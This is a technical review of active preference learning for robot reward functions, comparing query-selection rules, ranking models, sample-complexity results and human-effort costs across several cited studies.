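The logarithm in the information gain formula is large only when some weights make an answer much more likely than it is on average. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate this with two questions that volume removal scores equally. In the first, both trajectories are equally good under every sampled weight vector, so the person is equally likely to pick either and the learner gains nothing. In the second, half of the weight vectors make the person almost certain to pick $\xi_1$ and the rest make her almost certain to pick $\xi_2$. Under each weight vector, the likely answer is then about twice as probable as it is on average, so the learner gains nearly one bit.

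A learner that uses information gain therefore doesn't need a separate rule to avoid hard questions, because its score already subtracts the person's uncertainty as predicted by the choice model. That model treats a question as hard only when the trajectories have similar rewards, so the score doesn't account for difficulty that comes from long videos or from movements that are easy to overlook.

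Volume removal has one theoretical advantage. Sadigh and colleagues proved that the greedy method removes a volume not too far below what the best sequence of questions would remove. Bıyık and colleagues have no comparable guarantee for information gain, but they point out that the volume removal guarantee concerns the belief before rescaling, so it has little bearing on how well the robot learns, and a sequence of identical videos would satisfy it perfectly.

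### The two rules in experiments with pairs

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract system with six state variables, a car on a highway, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal. They generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories for the learner to choose from and repeated each experiment 100 times with different reward functions. With information gain, the learner learned the weights faster on all four tasks, and the simulated users made fewer wrong choices, especially on the early questions.

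The rule also did best on three of the tasks when the learner optimised the trajectories directly instead of searching the list. The researchers left out the Fetch arm because its large action space made the optimisation too slow.

Adding an "About Equal" answer helped both rules, and it helped volume removal a great deal. An identical pair is no longer the best possible question, but it still scores close to the maximum. For $\delta = 1$, a person shown an identical pair says "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. This gives a volume removal score of 0.64, compared with the maximum of 0.67 for three equally likely answers. Information gain still performed better.

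Part of the benefit came from the information in "About Equal" answers. When the learner discarded them, it learned more slowly on three tasks, with little difference on the abstract system. The option also helped when each simulated user had a different threshold $\delta$ that the learner had to infer.

The researchers then tested both rules on real people, 15 in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with the physical Fetch arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, mixed in random order, and had to pick one of the two trajectories. After every question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and reported whether they could tell the options apart.

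Participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as significantly easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, a significant difference for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005) but not for the arm. At the end of the two simulations, they saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward function and preferred the one whose reward function was learned using information gain (p < 0.05).

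This is good evidence that the choice of rule matters to people as well as to simulated users. But participants first ranked the features in plain language to help them stay consistent, so they may have been more reliable than ordinary robot owners. The proof that volume removal can choose identical videos applies to every $K$, but all of these experiments used $K = 2$, so they don't show how much easier people would find it to choose from four or five trajectories selected by information gain.

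### Searching for a set of K trajectories

The number of candidate sets grows very quickly with $K$. The learner can form the following numbers of sets from a pool of 1,000 trajectories.

| $K$ | Number of possible sets |
|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 |
| 3 | about 166 million |
| 4 | about 41 billion |
| 5 | about 8.3 trillion |

A list of 500,000 sets can hold every pair from this pool, but only about one in 83,000 of the sets of four. The learner can still score a random sample of sets, and the best of 500,000 is probably quite good. But as $K$ grows, that set is less likely to be close to the best possible one, so the search may lose some of the theoretical advantage of a larger $K$.

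The learner can optimise the trajectories directly, without a pool. If 70 numbers describe the movement of a robot arm, the learner adjusts 140 numbers for a pair and 350 for a set of five. This grows much more slowly than the number of possible sets in a pool, but the score usually has many local maxima, and each evaluation takes longer for larger sets because the choice probabilities cover more trajectories. The 45-second waits in the study by Palan and colleagues were for pairs.

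The learner can reduce computation by building the set one trajectory at a time, each time adding the one that raises the score most. This is greedy in a different sense from before, because the learner is choosing the options within one question. A question with a single trajectory has no information gain, so the learner could start with the best pair. With a pool of 1,000, extending that pair to four trajectories takes only 1,995 more evaluations.

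This can go wrong even in the small robot example. At $\beta = 0.5$, adding a third trajectory to A and B lowers the information gain, so a learner that stops when no addition helps will show only the pair, which gives 0.080 bits. It then misses the set of all four, which gives 0.087 bits. The loss is tiny here, but it isn't guaranteed to be small in general. Researchers describe information gain as submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, as more questions are added, but this property doesn't carry over to adding options to the same question.

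### Sets that are good to recommend

Greedy construction works better when the learner aims for a good decision instead of an accurate estimate of the weights. The expected value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve the eventual decision. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes it as a principled way to choose questions, where the learner asks the question that will lead to the best recommendation on average.

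Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a simpler way to search for such questions. They proved that, under what they call very general assumptions, the best set to ask about is also the best set to recommend. A recommendation set is a list from which the person takes her favourite, as on a shopping website, and its value is the reward she can expect from that favourite:

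$$V(Q) = \mathbb{E}_w \Big[ \max_{\xi \in Q} R(\xi) \Big]$$

Suppose the learner asks a person who never errs to pick the best trajectory from a set $Q$, and the robot must then perform one trajectory. The robot can always perform the one the person picked, so the expected reward after asking is at least $V(Q)$.

Replacing each trajectory in $Q$ with the one the robot would perform if she picked it gives a new set $Q'$. If she chooses from $Q'$ directly, she can do at least as well as the robot did for her, because $Q'$ contains whatever it would have performed. Asking about $Q$ is therefore worth at most $V(Q')$. Together, these two facts mean that the highest value the learner can reach by asking equals the highest value of any recommendation set, and that asking about the best recommendation set reaches it.

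The argument requires that the person picks her true favourite and that the learner can show her any trajectory the robot might later perform. It also considers only the decision made after the next answer, which is why the title includes the word "myopically". If she makes mistakes, changing the options also changes how often she picks the wrong one, so the step from $Q$ to $Q'$ can fail. Viappiani and Boutilier instead give worst-case guarantees for two models of error, a constant error rate and a version of the softmax model.

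$V(Q)$ is submodular in the options themselves, because a new trajectory helps only people who like it better than everything already in the set, and there are fewer such people as the set grows. Building the set greedily, one trajectory at a time, therefore achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the value of the best set. Choosing four trajectories from a pool of 1,000 this way takes 3,994 evaluations, compared with about 41 billion to check every possible set.

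*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) applies this method to advising people on how to reverse an automated decision. Its 63% guarantee assumes that users answer without error, although the system uses a softmax-type model of their answers. The percentage also depends on where the reward scale starts, because the proof requires that no reward be negative. Adding a constant to all rewards changes what 63% of the best value means, and that constant can't be inferred from the person's choices.

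Choosing questions to improve the robot's decision can lead to different questions than choosing them by information gain. In the robot example without errors, comparing A and C gives 1 bit of information and comparing A and B gives only half a bit, so information gain favors A and C. Either comparison lets the robot earn an expected reward of 0.5, so a learner that considers only the next decision ranks them equally. But if the learner can ask two pairwise questions, starting with A and C leads to the better decision, because the second question can then identify the user exactly and the robot can earn a reward of 1, compared with at most 0.75 after starting with A and B.

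For the person answering, a recommendation set has the clear advantage of containing trajectories she might want. Viappiani and Boutilier, in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, say this means there is no trade-off between exploration and exploitation, since the robot can learn about her while offering her good options.

### Showing trajectories that improve

The trajectories that maximise information gain can stay mediocre, so Dennler and colleagues designed an alternative called CMA-ES-IG. It builds on CMA-ES, an optimisation method that needs only a ranking of candidates, not numerical scores.

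CMA-ES keeps a normal distribution over the feature space. In each round it draws some candidates, and the person ranks them. The centre of the distribution then moves towards the candidates the person ranked highly, and the distribution stretches in directions that have led to improvement. The trajectories get better over time, but they tend to be similar to each other because most draws fall close to the centre.

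To spread out the trajectories, CMA-ES-IG draws a larger number of candidates, sorts them into $K$ clusters with k-means, and shows the person the centre of each cluster. Despite its name, the method uses this clustering instead of calculating the information gain of a set, on the reasoning that trajectories far apart in the feature space are easier to rank. The learner also updates a belief over the reward weights after each ranking, but in the published algorithm this belief doesn't influence which trajectories it shows next.

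Dennler and colleagues first simulated 100 users, each ranking four trajectories per round for 30 rounds. The table gives averages over all rounds for the smallest and largest numbers of features they tested. Alignment measures how closely the learned weights match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, 4 features | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
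| Alignment, 32 features | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Reward of trajectories shown, 4 features | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Reward of trajectories shown, 32 features | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Time to generate a query, 32 features | 5.3 ms | 0.2 ms | 6,256 ms |

Information gain learned the weights more accurately with 4 or 8 features, but CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32. Some of that reversal may be due to the difficulty of searching for the most informative set in many dimensions, rather than a flaw in information gain as a goal, though the reason matters little to someone using the robot.

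In four further simulations, with a spacecraft, a car, a robot face and a robot voice, each trajectory had four features. Information gain was slightly more accurate in every simulation, but CMA-ES-IG again showed much better trajectories.

Fourteen people then used all three methods to teach two robots. An arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small social robot called Blossom made gestures to express happiness, sadness or anger. In each query, participants ranked three trajectories, which the researchers considered few enough to remember. Participants could also save a favourite to compare with later ones and ask to see the trajectory the learner currently predicted to be best.

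On average, participants rated how well the robot adapted at 5.18 with CMA-ES-IG, 4.69 with CMA-ES and 4.48 with information gain. For ease of use, the average ratings were 5.50, 4.87 and 5.13, respectively. CMA-ES-IG's lead was significant over both alternatives for adaptation, but only over CMA-ES for ease of use. When participants ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63.

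The paper gives the rating scale as 0 to 8 in one place and 1 to 7 in another, so the size of the rating differences is hard to judge. The preference for CMA-ES-IG is clear enough, but the participants' true reward functions were unknown, so the study couldn't test whether the robot learned them better with it. The handovers had four features and the gestures had six, and in simulations with so few features, information gain was more accurate. People may therefore prefer to teach with a method that learns their preferences slightly less well.

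### Two similar trajectories in one set

Dennler and colleagues argue that the person faces a tie if any two trajectories in the set are close in the feature space. They derive this from the probability of a single pick, but a person picking the best trajectory faces a tie only if that trajectory is one of the close pair.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a set of three has one trajectory with a reward of 3 and two near-copies with a reward of 0. Under the softmax model, the person picks the best one 91% of the time, and her uncertainty is 0.53 bits. If instead two near-copies have a reward of 3 and the third trajectory has 0, she picks each of the good ones 49% of the time, and her uncertainty is 1.14 bits. As the gap in reward widens, her uncertainty falls to zero in the first case but only to one bit in the second.

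For rankings the claim holds, and her uncertainty about the full order is about 1.4 or 1.5 bits in both cases.

Her favorite trajectory is unknown in advance, so any two similar trajectories could tie for best. Near-copies can also distort what the learner infers from her choices under the softmax model, as with the two fast trajectories A and A′. Showing varied trajectories is therefore still a sensible default, but the learner shouldn't reject an otherwise good set because it contains two similar trajectories that she almost certainly won't pick.

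Trajectories that are far apart in the feature space can also tie. A and C are far apart because one changes only speed and the other only distance from people, but someone who values the two changes equally can't choose between them.

### Learning only what changes behaviour

Most selection rules try to identify every reward weight. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that this can waste questions, because many different weights lead to the same behaviour and a person gains nothing from helping the learner distinguish those weights.

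Information gain can give a high score to a question whose answer won't change what the robot should do. After the person with weights (1, 0.5) in the previous section picks A from all four trajectories without error, asking her to compare C and D would still give the learner a full bit. But if the robot will only ever perform one of these four, it should perform A whatever she answers.

Wilde and colleagues had earlier proposed selecting pairs by regret, the reward lost by acting on the wrong weights. Their learner picks two plausible weight vectors where mistaking one for the other would cause high regret, and shows the best trajectory for each. This finds good trajectories faster than information gain does, but it requires computing the best trajectory for any weights, which is often slow.

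Ellis and colleagues let the designer specify what it means for two reward functions to be equivalent. A function $f(w, w')$ is high when the weights $w$ and $w'$ agree on whatever matters for the task. The learner chooses the set that maximises

$$\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w, w'}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\, P(q \mid Q, w')\, f(w, w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\big]}$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws from the current belief. The formula gives the average agreement that two draws from the updated belief would have after the person's answer. The learner can calculate it from the samples it already has, without drawing new ones for each possible answer. If $f$ is instead the logarithm of the updated belief at $w$, the rule reduces to information gain.

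In the robot example, $f$ could be 1 if two weight vectors have the same best trajectory and 0 otherwise. With four equally likely users, two randomly drawn weight vectors have the same best trajectory a quarter of the time. If people don't make mistakes, asking about A and C raises this to one half, and asking about all four raises it to 1. Once the answers show that someone's favourite is A, all the remaining weight vectors have A as their best trajectory, so comparing C and D has no value.

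That conclusion depends on where the robot will work. In a narrow corridor where its speed is fixed, it might have to choose between C and D. Ellis and colleagues therefore calculate $f$ on trajectories from the environment in which the robot will eventually operate, even if the person answers questions about a simulator. They tested three versions of $f$, based on whether two reward functions predict the same answers, how they rank trajectories, and EPIC, an established measure of distance between reward functions.

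They report improvements of up to 85% over existing methods in learning rewards that transfer to new environments. The experiments used pairs, although the formula works for any $K$. Before learning starts, the designer has to know which differences in behaviour matter. If $f$ leaves out something the person cares about, the learner chooses its queries without taking it into account.

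## Choosing the best option compared with ranking and repeated pairs

If a person picks A as the best of four robot trajectories, the learner can infer that she prefers A to each of B, C and D. That covers three of the six possible pairs, but her answer doesn't reveal how B, C and D compare with each other. She has already watched all four videos, so she could probably compare those too. This is why Palan and colleagues asked people for a full ranking instead of a single pick.

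There are 24 ways to order four trajectories, so a ranking can carry up to $\log_2 24 = 4.58$ bits, compared with 2 bits for a single pick. A ranking carries less if some orders are impossible. In the robot example, B is the exact opposite of A, so with a linear reward B is the worst trajectory whenever A is the best. Suppose the person never errs and the learner considers all directions of her weights equally likely. Her pick of the best trajectory also reveals the worst, so a ranking adds only the order of the middle two. That leaves eight possible orders, or 3 bits. To get the third bit without a ranking, the learner would have to ask about the middle two separately.

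With three or more features, the learner can find sets of four trajectories for which all 24 orders are possible.

### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett-Luce model extends the softmax choice model to rankings. In this model, the person picks the best of all $K$ trajectories, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until only one remains. If $\xi_{(k)}$ is the trajectory she ranks in position $k$, multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives

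$$P(\xi_{(1)} \succ \dots \succ \xi_{(K)} \mid Q, w) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi_{(k)}))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(\beta R(\xi_{(j)}))}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the user who values speed picks A first with probability 0.534, then C from the remaining three with probability 0.422, then D over B with probability 0.731. The probability of the ranking A, C, D, B is the product, 0.165. The ranking A, D, C, B is equally likely and also agrees with her true rewards, so about a third of her rankings agree with them.

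Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, describe a ranking as a series of winners drawn without replacement. If a person names only her $m$ favourites in order, the probability of her answer is a product of $m$ factors, one for each pick, and $m = 1$ is the ordinary best-of-many choice. McFadden's Gumbel noise gives the same formula if she assigns each trajectory one noisy value and sorts by it.

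Since every factor is a softmax, the model inherits the softmax's problems with near-copies and decoys. It also assumes that the person ranks the videos from best to worst and chooses equally carefully at every stage. Someone who starts by discarding the worst video would produce rankings with different probabilities, even if she made each choice by a softmax rule.

If all four kinds of user are equally likely and $\beta = 1$, a ranking of the four trajectories yields 0.67 bits, about twice the 0.32 bits from a single pick. The advantage is larger for less reliable people. When answers are close to random, the information in a choice is proportional to the variance of the rewards in the set. For a random subset of $m$ trajectories, that variance is on average proportional to $1 - 1/m$. The information from a pick from four is therefore proportional to $3/4$. A full ranking consists of successive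 picks from four, three and two, so its information is proportional to $3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 23/12$, about 2.6 times as much.

Asking a person for only the best and worst trajectories takes less effort than asking for a full ranking. Market researchers call this best-worst scaling. With four trajectories, it leaves only the order of the middle two unknown. The table compares the possible answers, assuming the person picks the worst trajectory by a softmax over the negated rewards.

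| Answer about A, B, C and D | Pairs it settles | Ceiling (bits) | Person who never errs (bits) | Very unreliable person, relative to one pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 of 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Best and worst | 5 of 6 | 3.58 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Full ranking | 6 of 6 | 4.58 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Six separate comparisons | 6 of 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

In this example, naming the worst trajectory adds nothing when the person never errs, because the learner already knows that it is the opposite of the best. It nearly doubles the information from an unreliable person, because it gives a second, partly independent check on the same preference.

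### Treating a ranking as separate pairs

A learner built for pairwise comparisons can still use a ranking if the designer splits it into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treats each pair as a separate answer. But the pairs in a ranking are not independent. Six separate answers about four trajectories can combine in 64 ways, and 40 of those contain a contradiction that a ranking cannot, such as A over C, C over D and D over A. The pairs also share errors, because a person who overrates A will bias all three comparisons involving A in its favour.

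Suppose the person ranks the trajectories in the order A, C, D, B, and the learner starts with a probability of one quarter for each kind of user. With $\beta = 1$, it ends up with the following beliefs.

| What the user values | After the pick of A | After the ranking | After six "independent" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More speed | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Less speed | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| More distance | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
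| Less distance | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The learner in the last column is overconfident. When answers are nearly random, it counts the ranking as six separate comparisons worth 3 in total, but the ranking is worth only $23/12$. This overstates the evidence by a factor of 1.6, and the factor rises to 2.9 with nine trajectories and 36 pairs.

Splitting rankings into pairs harms the best-fitting weights much less than it harms the belief. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that if people follow the Plackett-Luce model and the reward is linear, the estimates from the split pairs and from the full formula both approach the true weights as the number of rankings grows. The full formula is more precise for the same number of rankings, but the difference is small when answers are nearly random. In that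 case, a calculation from the two formulas shows that splitting rankings of four is about as precise as using the full formula with 94% as many rankings. For rankings of nine, the figure is about 88%.

Splitting is therefore a reasonable shortcut for fitting a reward function to a large dataset. It is a worse choice when the learner uses its belief to select the next question or decide when to stop, because splitting makes that belief overconfident.

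A single pick can also provide pairwise evidence. Saha and Gopalan take all the picks of either of two items and compute the share that went to one of them. Under the softmax model, this share estimates the probability of choosing that item when only the two are shown. After $v$ picks of either item, the chance that the share is too high by $\eta$ or more is at most $e^{-2v\eta^2}$. For $\eta = 0.1$, getting this chance below 5% takes 150 picks. If the learner asks only about A and C, that means 150 questions. If it shows all four trajectories, it needs about 205, because the speed user picks A or C only 73% of the time. Those answers also provide evidence about other pairs. The method depends on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so near-copies distort the share.

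### How many questions larger sets save

Several theorems about sample complexity, the number of questions a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, seem to contradict the argument for larger sets. Saha and Gopalan study a learner that has to find a good item among $n$ items, each with its own unknown score. In each round, it shows $K$ items and observes one winner, which the softmax model determines. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it must end up with an item that would beat the best one more than $\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$ of the time. In the worst case, any such learner needs a number of rounds of at least the order of

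$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

This bound doesn't depend on the size of the set, so it is the same as for pairs. Saha and Gopalan explain that a larger set tests more items at once, but those items compete for a single win, which offsets the gain. If people instead rank their top $m$ items, the bound falls by a factor of $m$, and the paper gives algorithms that reach it up to logarithmic factors.

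This result is compatible with a ceiling of $\log_2 K$ bits per answer, because only a person who makes no mistakes can reach it. The theorem's worst case is a set of almost equally good items, where answers are nearly random. Giving each item its own score is like giving each trajectory its own feature, and in that case even a very large set gives at most twice as much information as a pair, which would roughly halve the number of questions. That saving matters in practice, but it doesn't show up in theorems about the order of a quantity, which leave out constant factors. The top-$m$ result fits too, because each further position in the ranking adds nearly as much information as the first.

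In *PAC Ranking from Pairwise and Listwise Queries*, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018) reached a similar conclusion for finding the best $k$ items and for ranking all of them. In their setting, people only pick the best item in each set, and even the worst item has some minimum chance of beating the best. Their lower bounds don't depend on the size of the set, so larger sets can reduce the number of questions by at most a constant factor. In their numerical experiments, the learner still needed fewer questions as the sets grew. They also report an earlier result by Chen, Li and Mao that, without the minimum chance, the number of questions can fall by a factor as large as the number of items in the set.

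How much a larger set helps thus depends on the items. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, give a formula for this. Let $\theta_i$ be the exponential of item $i$'s scaled reward, $\Delta_i$ the gap between the best $\theta$ and $\theta_i$, and $\bar{\theta}_K$ the average of the $K$ largest values of $\theta$. Their algorithm for finding the best item needs a number of rounds of the order of

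$$\bar{\theta}_K \, \ln(K/\delta) \, \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{\ln(1/\Delta_i)}{\min(1, \Delta_i^2)}$$

Apart from a logarithm, $K$ matters only through $\bar{\theta}_K$, the average score of the $K$ best items, so larger sets help most when one item scores far above the rest. Suppose the best item scores 1. If all the others score 0.9, the average is 0.95 for pairs and 0.925 for sets of four, so the larger sets save almost nothing. If all the others score 0.1, the average falls from 0.55 to 0.325, a saving of about 40%.

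A robot's trajectories share features, so an answer about one also provides evidence about others. Zhu and colleagues analyse this case. With $d$ features and $N$ rankings, the error in the estimated weights is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than

$$C \sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

for some constant $C$. Halving this limit takes roughly four times as many rankings. The formula has the same form for pairs, full rankings and rankings split into pairs, so it doesn't reveal any benefit from a larger $K$. According to Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a 2025 paper by Lee, Yi and Oh filled this gap by proving that longer rankings can reduce the number of questions if the learner selects informative options. Lee and colleagues also found that splitting the rankings into pairs worked better in practice.

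Even a good estimate of the weights doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Zhu and colleagues measure the error in the weights mainly in the directions in which the options varied. For pairwise comparisons, they construct cases where a system that acts on the best-fitting weights loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many answers it is trained on. They propose pessimism, which means marking down actions that the data barely cover. A robot owner faces the same risk if the robot later considers a kind of movement that no query included, even if each query showed many videos.

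### Rankings from people who disagree

Rankings have a further advantage when answers come from several people and the learner doesn't know who gave which answer. In the banana example, suppose half of the users rank the shelves top, middle, bottom, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as if everybody were indifferent. Best-of-three choices would show the disagreement, because nobody would pick the middle shelf, but they wouldn't show whether it was everyone's second choice or everyone's last. Rankings would show this because each one gives a single person's whole order, even if that person is anonymous.

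Myers and colleagues rely on a theorem by Zhao and colleagues that specifies how long the rankings should be. If the users follow a mixture of $M$ Plackett-Luce models, unlimited rankings of $K$ trajectories are generally enough to recover the mixture when

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

Six trajectories are enough for two reward functions, and eight are enough for six reward functions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller sets may also work.

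In simulations with two reward functions, pairs of simulated users answered 15 ranking queries, each with six trajectories. A learner that assumed a single reward function made little progress, while the error of a learner that allowed for two fell steadily.

They then tested the method on people in two studies. In an online study, 24 participants ranked trajectories of a simulated spacecraft. Before each ranking, they received an instruction either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, but the learner had no access to that instruction. In the other study, 13 pairs of people ranked videos of a real robot putting a banana on a shelf, each person according to their own preferences. The learner chose 15 queries by information gain and 15 at random, again with six trajectories in each, and ten more rankings were used for testing.

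Information gain led to significantly faster learning in both studies (p < 0.05). With the spacecraft, nine or ten queries chosen by information gain predicted the test rankings as well as 15 random ones. With the robot, information gain saved only about 10% of the queries. These studies support choosing ranking queries carefully, but every participant gave rankings throughout, so they don't measure how much better rankings are than single picks or pairs. The designer must also specify the number of reward functions in advance.

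### Rankings by a vision-language model

Katkuri and colleagues compared rankings with pairs, but used a model as the annotator. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to train a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. In each of 182 rounds, the program made four queries using images drawn at random from the arm's past attempts. For each query, GPT-5.6 Luna either chose the better of two images or ranked three, four or five by how close they were to completing the task. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used its rewards to train the arm.

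The table gives the average success rate at the end of training, in percent, over five runs.

| Labels | Images per query | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, Plackett-Luce | 3 | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Ranking, Plackett-Luce | 4 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Ranking, Plackett-Luce | 5 | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Ranking, split into pairs | 3 | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Ranking, split into pairs | 4 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
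| Ranking, split into pairs | 5 | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Pairwise comparison with written analysis | 2 | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| True reward from the simulator | None | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Each run used about 728 calls to the model, except for runs in which comparisons included a written analysis, which took two calls per comparison and 1,456 in total. A ranking of five images contains ten pairs, so it gives ten times as many relations per call as a single comparison, but success rates showed no comparable gain. Pairs did slightly better than any Plackett-Luce ranking on the drawer task, and longer rankings weren't consistently better than shorter ones.

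The researchers emphasise that on each task at least one ranking size did about as well as the other methods or better, but picking the best of three sizes afterwards biases the comparison in favour of the rankings. The results also vary too much between runs to exclude a moderate benefit, with standard errors of up to 22 percentage points. The researchers tested Plackett-Luce against splitting at each ranking size and found one significant difference, for five images on the button task (p = 0.045). It was no longer significant after they corrected for making nine comparisons (p = 0.405).

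Using a single ranking of three images per round on the drawer task cut the number of calls to 182, but average success fell to 49% with Plackett-Luce and 55% with splitting. In a small follow-up with only three runs, choosing images from different stages of the task raised success from 27% to 93% with the same number of calls. This suggests that the choice of images can matter more than the length of the ranking.

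The queries showed single images and the annotator was a model, so the study provides no evidence about how much effort ranking takes for a person. It does show that rankings may produce no visible gain even when annotator fatigue is not a factor.

### Rankings of language model answers

The best-known use of rankings is in training InstructGPT, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2022. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI trained the reward model on these pairs. Zhu and colleagues later compared this procedure with using the full Plackett-Luce formula.

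By mid-2025, developers were using several kinds of feedback. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the pairwise Bradley-Terry model as widely used. For rankings, developers either use the Plackett-Luce formula or split the rankings into pairs, and some methods train the language model on rankings directly, without a separate reward model. Another approach is to ask how much better one answer in a pair is than the other, for example "slightly" or "significantly". Language models also supply some of the labels in place of people. For mathematics, a program can often check the answer against a known solution, so nobody has to compare answers.

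### Sliders and spoken corrections

Asking people how strongly they prefer one option to another also works in robotics. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people place a slider between two trajectories. If a person never errs, a slider position short of either end gives the difference in reward as a fraction of the largest difference she cares about, which narrows the possible weights much further than a pairwise choice does.

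In simulations of a car with ten features, alignment with the true weights after 20 questions chosen by information gain was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with a pairwise choice that included "About Equal". The slider's advantage was about as large when the learner chose questions at random.

The researchers also ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot served a drink. The slider led to significantly better predictions of participants' later answers (p < 0.001), but those answers were also slider positions, which probably favoured the slider. Participants' ratings of the trajectory the robot had learned to prefer didn't differ significantly between the two methods. Participants found the pairwise choice slightly easier (p < 0.01).

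The slider had 21 positions, so an answer could carry up to 4.4 bits. But in modeling real users, the researchers assumed noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the positions people intend are spread evenly over the scale, an answer with that much noise gives less than 1 bit of information about the intended position.

People can also say what they would change. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the person watches one trajectory and gives a correction such as "move farther from the stove". A neural network represents trajectories and sentences as vectors in the same space. Adding the sentence's vector to the trajectory's vector gives a vector for an imaginary improved trajectory, and the learner infers that the person would prefer this trajectory to the one she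 saw.

The learner also assumes that she mentioned the most useful change. It samples other sentences she could have used and infers that she prefers the result of her own correction to the result of each alternative. The learner thus treats her sentence like a best-of-many choice from everything she could have said, and splits that choice into pairs.

In user studies with ten people each, participants scored this method 23.9% higher on average than pairwise comparisons, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient. These figures first appeared in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), an earlier version of the work. Hirota and colleagues added a way to select trajectories by information gain, which raised the scores by another 8.3% over random selection.

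The time saving is modest, given that people watch one trajectory per question instead of two. The method also needs preparation that a best-of-many choice query doesn't. Before the robot in the kitchen study could learn from anyone, the researchers had to collect 321 trajectories and pair them with sentences describing how they differed. In the two simulated environments, the trained network matched sentences to the right direction of change about 83% and 85% of the time, so it would misread roughly one correction in six.

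## The burden on the person and the number of options to show

A spoken correction requires the person to watch one trajectory, a pairwise comparison requires two, and a best-of-many choice query requires $K$. Information gain does not measure the effort of watching and remembering these trajectories and staying alert. That effort affects whether the last two premises of the argument for larger sets hold, namely that people pick the best of many as reliably as the better of two, and that judging a larger set is less work than answering more questions.

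### What a larger set costs

If each clip of the robot lasts 10 seconds and the clips play one after another, a pair takes 20 seconds to watch and a set of four takes 40.

The person also has to remember what she saw. By the time the fourth clip ends, half a minute has passed since the first one ended. She only needs to remember the best clip so far and compare each new one with it, which takes $K - 1$ comparisons, or three for a set of four. If she is unsure and checks every pair, it takes six.

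As a query shows more options, the number of comparisons a person must make grows faster than the information in their answer. Choosing the best of four options takes three comparisons and gives at most 2 bits, which two pairwise questions can also give with only two comparisons. Choosing the best of eight takes at least seven comparisons and gives at most 3 bits.

Each comparison is another chance to make a mistake, and the softmax model already accounts for some of these mistakes. With $\beta = 2$, the speed user picks A over C 88% of the time but picks A from all four trajectories only 78% of the time, because there are more alternatives to A. If she also forgets what the first clip looked like, $\beta$ falls and her choices become less reliable still.

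Fatigue depends on the whole session. Larger sets could reduce it, since the person answers fewer questions, but each question is harder.

| Cost | How it changes with $K$ | Side-by-side display | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | Proportional to $K$ when clips play in turn | Lower if the differences are visible at a glance | Higher |
| Memory | More earlier clips to remember | Much lower | Lower |
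| Comparisons | At least $K - 1$ | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Error | Probably rises | Less forgetting, but divided attention | Less forgetting |
| Fatigue | Harder questions, but fewer of them | Lower if the session is shorter | Higher if she replays often |

Showing the clips side by side works best for still images. With four moving robots on one screen, a person can follow only one or two closely, so they will probably replay the clips and lose some of the time saved. A physical robot arm can perform only one trajectory at a time, and nobody can try two exoskeleton gaits at once. In such cases the designer can film the earlier trajectories or let people save a favourite, as Dennler and colleagues did.

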